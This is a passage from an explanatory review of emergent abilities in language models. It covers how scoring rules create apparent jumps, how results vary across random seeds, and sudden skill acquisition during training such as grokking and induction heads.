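Scores on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answers, can jump for a different reason. A model usually gets one point if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and zero otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and successively larger models give the correct one a probability of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. Their scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the probability of the correct option passes 0.5 at about the same model size on many questions, the average score jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism as a threshold applied to a smoothly changing quantity.

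### Tests with too few questions

A small test can make the change look even sharper. In the example above, a model with p = 0.6 gets 0.6% of the answers right. On a test with 100 questions, it has about a 55% chance (0.994¹⁰⁰) of getting none right and scoring zero, even though it can occasionally do the task. Researchers would need about 500 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

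Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the test's resolution. With n questions, scores can only be multiples of 1/n, so an accuracy much smaller than 1/n usually shows up as zero. The problem is worst with exact match, which turns moderate differences in p into differences between very small numbers. They also say that researchers often test too few large models, so the steep part of the curve has almost no data points.

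### The evidence for the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, which outside researchers could use in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, the score jumped for answers of four or five digits. The improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. When they generated more test questions, every model scored above chance even under exact match. The exact-match score also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from p^L.

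Berti and colleagues doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic skill. If a model answers 2724 instead of 9724 for 4237 + 5487, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of the larger test on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. The rise is large, but p^L also predicts a large rise. The larger test mainly shows that the small models' true scores were not zero. It covers only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two, so it shows little about the shape of the curve between sizes.

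Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at published BIG-bench results. With their cut-off of 100 for breakthroughness, at most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring rules ever produced a jump. In a list of emergent abilities that researchers had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two rules, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. This share is less striking if most tasks use those two rules anyway. Berti and colleagues call the cut-off too strict, since their own example of a jump from 20% to 90% scores only 8.5 on this measure.

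Rescoring the same outputs is better evidence, because only the scoring rule changes. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-bench had published. They replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which for a question with two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one. In the earlier example of four models, the Brier score falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under this score. However, Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in the comparison and say that one of them showed no jump under the original rule.

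Chance could also explain some jumps. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks by Schaeffer and colleagues' count, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 families of models. Anyone who searches these tens of thousands of combinations for abrupt curves will probably find a few, even if the scores are pure noise.

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt abilities. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct small photographs. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. They got similar jumps in networks that recognise handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network labelled several pictures in a row correctly.

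The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump without any abrupt change in the models. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some reported emergent abilities are probably artefacts. The experiments do not show that every jump in language models arises this way, and the researchers explicitly do not claim that.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier. They found that on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models even while the usual scores stayed near chance. They still thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because scores also jumped on classification tasks. The argument from classification tasks is weak because those tasks are usually scored as all-or-nothing too.

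Wei makes a stronger case in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. On a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself bends sharply away from its earlier trend. Loss is a continuous measure, so a threshold in the scoring cannot explain the bend.

Berti and colleagues point to abrupt gains in French–English translation measured by BLEU, which gives partial credit by comparing runs of up to four words with a reference translation. These jumps do not rule out the scoring explanation, because a score can give partial credit without being smooth. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues show that a three-word sentence identical to the reference gets a BLEU score of zero because it contains no run of four words.

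Wei also argues that the exact score is often the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This point about usefulness is reasonable and compatible with the scoring explanation. If a programmer can use only code that runs correctly, a model's usefulness to that programmer can rise abruptly even though its skill at predicting each token has improved smoothly.

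A jump in a benchmark score may also come from something other than the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Lu and colleagues on 22 tasks. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the jumps disappeared on all but two of the tasks. The larger models may therefore mainly have become better at learning from examples in a prompt, which would raise their scores on many unrelated tasks at once. Berti and colleagues caution that models have advanced a great deal since those experiments.

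### Measuring success rates close to zero

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead kept the exact score and measured it at a finer resolution. In its method, PassUntil, a model answers the same question repeatedly, with random sampling, until it has succeeded r times, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per question, the method could detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

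They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion weights and found that even the small ones, which score zero on ordinary tests, improved steadily with size. On three tasks, the success rate followed the formula

success rate ≈ e^(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants that depend on the task. This is the same curve as in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, with the length of the answer absorbed into c.

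Hu and colleagues used only models of up to 1.5 billion weights to predict how often a 2.4-billion-weight model would pass HumanEval, a programming test. They predicted 5.987% and the result was 5.990%, an error of 0.05%. The method was less accurate in other cases. Its error was about 3% on HumanEval for a second series of models with different training data, and 19% on a task that researchers often cite as an example of an emergent ability, in which the model guesses a film's title from emoji. The 2.4-billion-weight model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one used for the prediction, and it failed 94% of the HumanEval attempts, so none of these forecasts covered a sudden jump in scores.

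Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the success rate grew faster and faster compared with the formula. They call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, so there was too little data to tell whether the formula held.

Hu and colleagues prove that if a problem needs several correct steps in a row, and each step's success rate follows the formula, progress slows down relative to the formula rather than accelerating. The easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the hardest one limits further progress. To explain the acceleration, they suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that a larger model switches to one that improves faster with size. This explanation fits their curves, but they call their check of it superficial,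 and each task had only 20 questions. The result does show that even when finer measurement turns an apparent jump into a continuous curve, extrapolating from smaller models can miss the acceleration.

### Thresholds in the training loss

Model size may be the wrong quantity to plot scores against, since a small model trained on more data can outperform a larger one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used the training loss instead. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had almost the same scores, whatever their size.

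On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and only then began to rise. Two of these four are collections of exam questions, one in English (MMLU) and one in Chinese (C-Eval). The other two contain school mathematics problems in the same two languages. Du and colleagues describe a score S, rescaled so that chance is zero, as

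S = f(loss) if the loss is below η, and S = 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f increases as the loss falls. Since larger models have a lower loss when they train on the same amount of data, a threshold in the loss also appears as a threshold in size.

To test the scoring explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures. The average probability of the correct option began to rise at the same threshold, but the Brier score, for which lower is better, started to improve earlier. With four options, a model that gives each one a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75 if the errors on all four are added up. A model that is confidently wrong has a higher score, so it can improve towards 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. The score fell below 0.75 only once the loss had passed the threshold. A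 smooth curve under a continuous measure is therefore not always evidence of smooth progress in the skill.

This is some of the best evidence against a purely scoring-based explanation, but it shows a bend in the curve more than a jump, because scores climbed gradually past the threshold. Du and colleagues did not repeat the check with continuous measures on the mathematics problems. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their mix of text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so other developers cannot use it directly. Berti and colleagues cite two models with equal loss but very different abilities on unfamiliar kinds of text, so loss does not fully determine ability.

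Berti and colleagues also describe a sharper threshold, which Gu and colleagues found when they mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues also found a critical model size, and both transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text. This looks more like a phase transition than most benchmark jumps do, because researchers can vary the share of biographies while keeping the model's size fixed. They could then check whether the transition gets sharper in larger models, as a phase transition should.

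According to Berti and colleagues, a much broader survey by Sun and Wang found no abrupt transition on any of twelve benchmarks. It covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. However, these models differ in design and training data. If each family has its threshold at a different size, averaging over all of them produces a gradual curve.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps. It also points to sharp changes in continuous measures within single training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs with different random seeds can form two clusters even under a continuous score.

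### Can anyone forecast the jump?

Wei grants that a smooth measure would be very useful if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact score, but when he wrote his reply, he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Finding a measure that makes a jump disappear is easier once the large model's outputs are available. To make a forecast, researchers have to choose the measure beforehand, extend its trend to a larger model, and convert the result into the score people care about, and each step adds error.

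More recent work has improved forecasts of benchmark scores, but they remain much less reliable than forecasts of loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes some methods that predict loss from computing power and then the score from the loss, and others that identify groups of tasks with predictable scores. It also notes that finished models are harder to compare because developers usually train them further to follow instructions or suit users' preferences. This can change a model's scores considerably without any change in the computing power used for the original training.

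Another approach, which *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) attributes to Snell and colleagues, is to give smaller models extra training on the task itself. The ability then appears at a smaller model size, and researchers can use the shift to estimate where it will appear without the extra training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes comparing how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones (signal) with how much its scores fluctuate (noise). A benchmark with a high ratio is a better guide to large models when developers can test only small ones.

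In this debate, "unpredictable" means that researchers could not extrapolate an ability from smaller models. That is different from sensitive dependence, although the formula p^L does magnify errors. For a ten-token answer, overestimating p by 1% makes the predicted exact-match score about 10% too high. But this magnification depends on the answer's length and does not keep growing from one model size to the next. Cutting the error in p tenfold therefore cuts the error in the predicted score about tenfold. In the chaotic logistic map, cutting the initial error tenfold extends the forecast by only about three steps.

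A real threshold need not involve sensitive dependence either. In Du and colleagues' experiments, a model just past the threshold scored barely higher than one just short of it. The rise is hard to forecast because chance-level scores contain little information about where it will begin.

### Whether a jump deserves to be called emergence

Some researchers think the argument over scoring rules misses the point. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use "emergence" as physicists do, for cases in which a system reorganises so that a new and simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. Water consists of a huge number of molecules, but engineers can predict its flow from a few quantities such as mass and pressure. The simpler description can work without any abrupt change. On this view, a jump in a benchmark score is neither necessary nor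 sufficient for emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Scaling: adding more components produces a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly at a critical value, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation allows a new description.
- Compression: the system builds shorter internal representations and uses them.
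- Novel bases: it finds new building blocks with which to encode regularities.
- Generalisation: it can use what it has learned from one task to solve different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues set a higher standard of evidence for language models than for water. Water molecules are simple and nearly identical, so any complex pattern must come from their interactions. A language model takes in a great deal of structure from its training text, and training adjusts each of its weights individually, so a new ability may be just what the developers trained the model to have. Krakauer and colleagues think that words such as "learned" often describe such an ability well enough.

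Krakauer and colleagues apply the same standard to double descent, a pattern in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. They reject some researchers' proposal that it is an example of emergence, because ordinary regression can show the same pattern. They find more persuasive evidence in Guth and Ménard's work on image networks, where the peak in the error coincides with a change in the statistical structure of the learned weights.

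This narrower definition would clear up some of the confusion, but it does not settle whether the next model will be able to do something new. A skill can be dangerous even if nobody has found a simple mechanism behind it, and Wei and colleagues say that risks from larger models deserve attention whether or not they count as emergent.

Looking for mechanisms inside a model could still help separate real changes from artefacts, because a scoring rule cannot alter them. Berti and colleagues suggest asking whether researchers can find a simple internal circuit that develops along with the ability, whether interfering with it changes the behaviour, and whether knowing its state allows prediction without the details of individual weights. Researchers have begun to test a few abilities this way, but most of the 137 on Wei and colleagues' list remain untested.

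## Identical models trained from different random seeds

A graph of benchmark scores against model size usually shows one training run at each size. If a developer repeats a run with a different random seed, most scores change only slightly. For some skills, however, the scores are bimodal, which means they form two clusters, one from runs that learned the skill and one from runs that didn't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on the same tasks to find out how often these clusters produce apparent jumps.

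### Adding longer numbers than in training

In one task, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits. The test used 40-digit numbers, so a model needed a method that works beyond the lengths it had seen. To make this feasible, the answers were written backwards, starting from the last digit, and markers showed which digits lined up.

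Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers and, separately, the number of attention heads (units that fetch information from earlier tokens) in each layer. At each size they trained 200 models with different seeds. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Each test had 64,000 sums, so the results cannot be due to having too few questions.

At many sizes, the 200 models split into a cluster with high scores and a cluster with low ones. Zhao and colleagues then drew scaling curves the usual way, with one run per size and the same seed number at every size. Some seeds gave a smooth curve and others a sudden jump. Even with the same seed number, a small model's starting weights have no meaningful relation to a larger model's, so the runs are not linked. Each curve is in effect a series of independent draws, and it jumps when one model lands in the low cluster and the next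 larger model lands in the high one.

The most common score across the 200 seeds also jumped at a certain size. The mean score rose much more gradually, as did the share of successful runs (those that got more than 20% of answers right) and the mean score among those runs. Zhao and colleagues name one exception, which is that the share of successful runs rose abruptly from two layers to three.

A simple mixture shows how the most common score can jump while the mean hardly changes pace. Suppose that a successful run scores 0.9 and a failed one 0.05. If a share p of the runs succeed, then

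mean score = 0.9 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

| Share of successful runs | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.9 |

When the share of successful runs rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the mean score rises from 0.39 to 0.56, but the most common score jumps from 0.05 to 0.9. A developer who trains one model at each of these two sizes has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like an emergent ability. The reverse has a 16% chance and looks as if the larger model had lost the skill. In the remaining 48%, both runs have the same outcome and the graph shows no change.

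Larger models can look worse on average if a smaller share of their training runs succeed. On a second task, counting from one number to another, the mean score fell and then rose again as the models got wider, but the mean among runs that scored above 50% kept improving.

### The smallest model that can succeed

The two clusters separated abruptly as the models grew. In the smallest addition models, every run failed. Once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some runs did very well. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires. The counting task supports this interpretation, since single-layer models of any width failed on sequences longer than those they had trained on, even though they were nearly perfect at the trained lengths.

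This onset came at smaller model sizes than the jump in the most common score. A model can therefore be large enough to learn a skill even though most training runs at that size do not learn it.

It is still somewhat uncertain how abrupt the onset is. If all 200 runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that every run fails. Layers also come in whole numbers, so nobody can test a model with 2.5 layers to see whether the success rate jumps or just rises steeply.

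### Two clusters in Qwen2.5

Training a language model from scratch 80 times is expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead took the finished Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the collection of English exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

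- With 5% MMLU data, most of the models scored close to 0%.
- With 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and the other scored 25% or more.
- With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher.

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model near 0% isn't giving valid answers. The clusters mainly separate runs that learned to answer in the multiple-choice format from runs that did not. This transition differs from the one Du and colleagues found on MMLU, where scores began to rise above guessing once loss fell below a threshold.

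Model size had a similar effect to the amount of MMLU data. With the 10% mixture, all 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-weight version scored around or above the guessing level. Its runs also split into clusters, but at lower proportions of MMLU data. The evidence is weaker there because those tests used only 20 seeds per mixture.

To check that the scoring rule had not created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the MMLU answers and applied Hartigan's dip test. This test uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of runs at or below each value. If a distribution has a single peak, the curve steepens up to the peak and flattens after it. Two clusters produce a steep climb, a flat stretch and another steep climb. The dip is the largest gap between the measured curve and the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could produce. If the distribution for the 10%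 mixture had only one peak, a dip as large as the measured one would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

The test rejects a single peak, but it doesn't show how many peaks there are or what causes them. Among the low-scoring models with 5% MMLU data, the loss also showed clusters that were not visible in the accuracy. By contrast, the overall training loss of the 80 runs formed one smooth peak, so the clusters do not simply separate good training runs from bad ones.

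Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check on the addition models. They took the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer and averaged it over all the sums. This score changes smoothly if the token probabilities do, and the clusters remained. In the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out under this score, and their cluster was less distinct.

### A grammar rule with two solutions

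In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one, but only the second rule is correct in English. The first rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On a test with sentences of this kind, a model that follows the first rule scores 0% and one that follows the second scores 100%.

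The researchers trained 80 models per setting and varied how many of the other training sentences were nested, which favours the correct rule. With 10% nested sentences, some runs scored 0% and others 80–100%. Even when all of the other sentences were nested, some runs learned the wrong rule. With 90% nested sentences, three-layer models formed one cluster around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule consistently, but the seed still affected which one.

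This experiment partly contradicts the idea that gradual changes underlie every jump. The mean score rose from near zero to about 80% when the share of nested sentences reached 10%, so the chance of success can evidently also change abruptly, at least between the settings the researchers tried.

### Thresholds and scoring artefacts

These results suggest that the scoring rule doesn't explain every jump, because changing the rule did not merge the clusters. The scoring rule still explains jumps in abilities that improve smoothly under a continuous score.

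Some skills do seem to require a minimum model size, but a graph with one run per size can put that minimum in the wrong place. If one small model lacks a skill, another model of the same size may still have it. If one run in twenty succeeds, a developer needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. To forecast a larger model's abilities, researchers would need to estimate both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

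The main weakness is in generalizing from these experiments to large language models. The addition and grammar models were small and trained on artificial data. The Qwen2.5 experiment replaced the upper layers of a pretrained model instead of pretraining one from scratch. All 80 runs started with the same lower layers, which had already been trained on a huge amount of text, and had to relearn how to use them. Full pretraining might produce more variation, because every layer starts out random, or less, because it lasts much longer.

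### Full pretraining runs

The best public evidence on full pretraining comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed determined the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. Final accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs deviated strongly. Both were of models with 410 million weights, and in both the loss had spiked during training.

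The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If chance agreement is 25%, this means two runs gave the same answer to about 63% of the questions. They could have nearly equal scores despite giving different answers to the rest.

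Stable averages can therefore hide all-or-nothing skills. If a benchmark covered 100 skills, and each run had an independent 50% chance of learning each skill completely and otherwise didn't learn it at all, the total scores would form a single bell curve around 50%, with a standard deviation of only 5 points. To find clusters, researchers have to look at one skill at a time.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models from the same family with different random seeds. In one task, the model had to supply the next item in a sequence that had started to repeat. With some seeds, the smaller models never learned to do this, but the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned it with all ten seeds. This supports Zhao and colleagues' finding, using models with no replaced layers. But ten seeds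 are too few to map a distribution, and the main test for each skill used a single prompt.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five of the seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike across seeds, but the smallest models' predictions ended up about as different from each other as they had been at the start. Predictions were more alike across seeds for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words, nouns and verbs.

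Above 410 million weights, researchers have mostly measured how much overall scores vary:

- Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights from eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied by 2–4%, and the variation remained substantial when only the starting weights differed.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights.
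- *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten models with 7 billion weights that differ only in their starting weights. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the saved versions from these runs were not public in 2025, so outsiders could not search them for clusters.

Similar results from three runs are weak evidence against clusters. Even if half of all runs failed, three runs would all have the same outcome a quarter of the time.

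Runs can also fail more generally, with scattered results rather than a second cluster. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI design. Five reached a perplexity (e raised to the loss, so lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. These three were worse in general quality, whereas the failed runs in the Qwen2.5 experiment had ordinary training losses.

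Repeated pretraining is expensive, so *Signal and Noise* proposes estimating the ordinary noise between runs from how much scores fluctuate across the last saved versions of a single run. The paper tests this with ten billion-weight models trained from different starting weights and ten more trained with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also fluctuated more near the end of a single run. The method would miss a second cluster of runs, though, because a run that has failed to learn a skill may give steady scores to the end.

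Seed variation also affects comparisons between training methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed. The resulting variation in scores was about twice as large as the sampling margin of ±3.4 percentage points for a 1,000-question test. A developer who reports only the sampling margin can mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

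### Different outcomes without chaos

Differences between models trained from different seeds do not show that training is chaotic. In a chaotic system, nearly identical states grow far apart, but two seeds give a network unrelated random starting weights, so the runs are far apart from the start. They may settle in different basins, like balls released at different points in a mountain range.

Basins could also explain why the share of successful runs often changes gradually. As models grow, more of the starting weights may lie in the basin of the successful outcome, even though each run ends in one basin or the other. Below the minimum capacity, no successful outcome would exist, so the point where one first appears would resemble a bifurcation. This is only an interpretation, because Zhao and colleagues counted outcomes and did not map the basins.

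In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for separate basins by comparing copies of BERT, an older Google language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed determined only the initial weights of a small added output layer and the order of the data. Some copies relied on words the two sentences shared, so they might conclude from "The dog scared the cat" that the dog was scared by the cat.

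To compare two copies with weights A and B, the researchers mixed them:

mixed weights = α × A + (1 − α) × B, with α between 0 and 1

They then measured the loss of the mixed models. It stayed low between copies that used the same strategy but usually rose to a ridge midway between copies that used different ones. Juneja and colleagues call the low-loss regions on either side of the ridge basins. The word has a slightly different meaning in dynamical systems, but the two are closely related here because the regions trapped the training runs. Runs near the middle of a cluster moved further into it as training continued, while some near the edge drifted into the larger cluster.

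*Deep Ensembles* (2019) and *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) report that networks that start from entirely different random weights also end up in different regions of the space of weights. They may still have the same skills, because swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, moves a network to another point in that space without changing its behaviour. Juneja and colleagues cite research suggesting that many networks that seem separated by a ridge are connected after accounting for such swaps.

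Training could still be chaotic even if different seeds lead to separate basins. It could magnify tiny differences for a while before a run settles, which would make the outcome hard to predict when the starting weights are near a boundary between basins. Testing this requires pairs of runs with almost the same starting weights and exactly the same data order.

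## Skills that appear suddenly during one training run

The previous experiments compared finished models. To find out when a model acquires a skill, researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. For some skills, nearly all the improvement happens between two consecutive checkpoints. The model's size doesn't change during training, so it can't explain the jump. Chaos is at least possible here, because training applies a rule repeatedly.

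### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic results. One table showed division modulo 97, in which numbers return to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock. A network trained on half of the entries got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed little progress for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to get almost everything right. This improvement on unseen examples, long after a network has memorised its training data, is called grokking. The improvement came late here, but it may have taken hundreds of thousands of steps.

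The wait grows steeply as the amount of data shrinks. When the networks trained on 25–30% of another table, removing one percentage point of the data made the median wait 40–50% longer. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network during the wait. Their network learned addition modulo 113. It turns the two numbers a and b into angles, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

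score = a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over five values of k

Every cosine reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer. When the researchers deleted these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance, while deleting everything else slightly improved it.

Once they knew the mechanism, the researchers measured how well the network did at earlier stages of the run with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised. The mechanism then grew until epoch 9,400, although the ordinary loss hardly changed on either the training examples or the unseen ones. The loss on unseen examples dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, removed the memorised answers.

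The jump therefore came at the end of a long, gradual change. But Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could not predict when it would come, because they needed the finished network to find out which five frequencies to look for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

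### Induction heads

Language models trained on ordinary text go through a comparable change early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) links this change to two kinds of attention head that work together. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it. An induction head uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

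The effect shows up in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where the name "Dursleys" recurs. After the change, models predict the last part of a repeated "Dursleys" much better. But they become worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes until the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also use the previous token. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced the difference in loss. The evidence for large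 models is mostly correlational, based on as few as 15 checkpoints per run.

The timing of this change is fairly regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the formula

steps until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of text sequences per training step and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Doubling B shortens the wait by about 23%, and doubling C shortens it by about 35%. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it cannot explain differences between seeds.

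### Random timing in Pythia models

Baherwani and colleagues studied those differences in the 50 pretraining runs described earlier. The models belong to an open family called Pythia, and each run has 154 public checkpoints. The researchers counted a skill as present if the model's most likely next token after the test prompt was correct.

To find when the model learned the skill, they tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, discarded the half that could not contain the change, and repeated the process on the other half. Searching 154 checkpoints this way takes at most eight tests. The method relies on a model keeping a skill once it has learned it, which they checked. They estimated the time of the change as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

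Some runs never learned a given skill. Those that did learned it at very different points depending on the seed, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Broad progress was more regular. In the same family of runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that models began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, whatever the seed.

The scoring rule does not explain these jumps, because the probability of the correct token also stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. However, most checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about two billion training tokens) apart, so the change could look gradual at a finer scale. The jump also came at different steps for different prompts of the same task, so an average over many prompts would rise less abruptly than the curve for a single prompt.

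The jumps coincided with changes in attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a share of its attention, and these shares form its attention pattern. To test whether new patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted them:

1. Run the prompt through the first checkpoint that has the skill, and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Run the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one.
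3. Note how much the probability of the correct token rises, and repeat this for every head.
4. Replace the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once.

The last step recovered most of the improvement, although all the weights came from the earlier checkpoint. That checkpoint could evidently already do much of the remaining computation once its heads attended to the right tokens. In the copying task, the influential heads included a previous-token head and a head that attended to the token to be copied. In another task, the model had to work out which of two people received something. A head that had attended mainly to "John" switched to the correct answer, "Mary".

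This is stronger evidence than two curves rising together, but choosing the 16 heads on the same prompt used to measure their effect probably exaggerates that effect somewhat. Further prompts for the copying task in the largest models partly ease this concern. The most influential heads for different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads.

### One row at a time

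Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task where it is known. The model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A table called a sparse linear map lists the three input positions for each output bit, one row per output bit, and stays fixed throughout the run.

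There are 560 possible sets of three positions, and finding two of the correct ones doesn't help, because the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 if the third bit is unknown. A partly correct row therefore barely reduces the model's loss, which helps explain why the loss can stay flat for a long time.

The overall loss dropped several times, with plateaus in between. Plotting the loss for each output bit separately showed that each drop happened when the model learned one row. In one example, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the positions in the row being learned. With other random seeds, the model learned the rows in a different order and at different times.

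When the researchers biased every attention head towards the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned the task almost immediately, so the slow part was finding those positions. Models with more heads reached a lower loss, perhaps because each head searches for a pattern separately. That could also explain why larger language models tend to learn such skills earlier.

The task also shows how a smooth loss curve can hide sudden changes. With 16 rows, the steps are easy to see, but a language model may learn thousands of small skills at different times, and the small drops in loss add up to a curve that looks smooth.

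### Forecasting the jump

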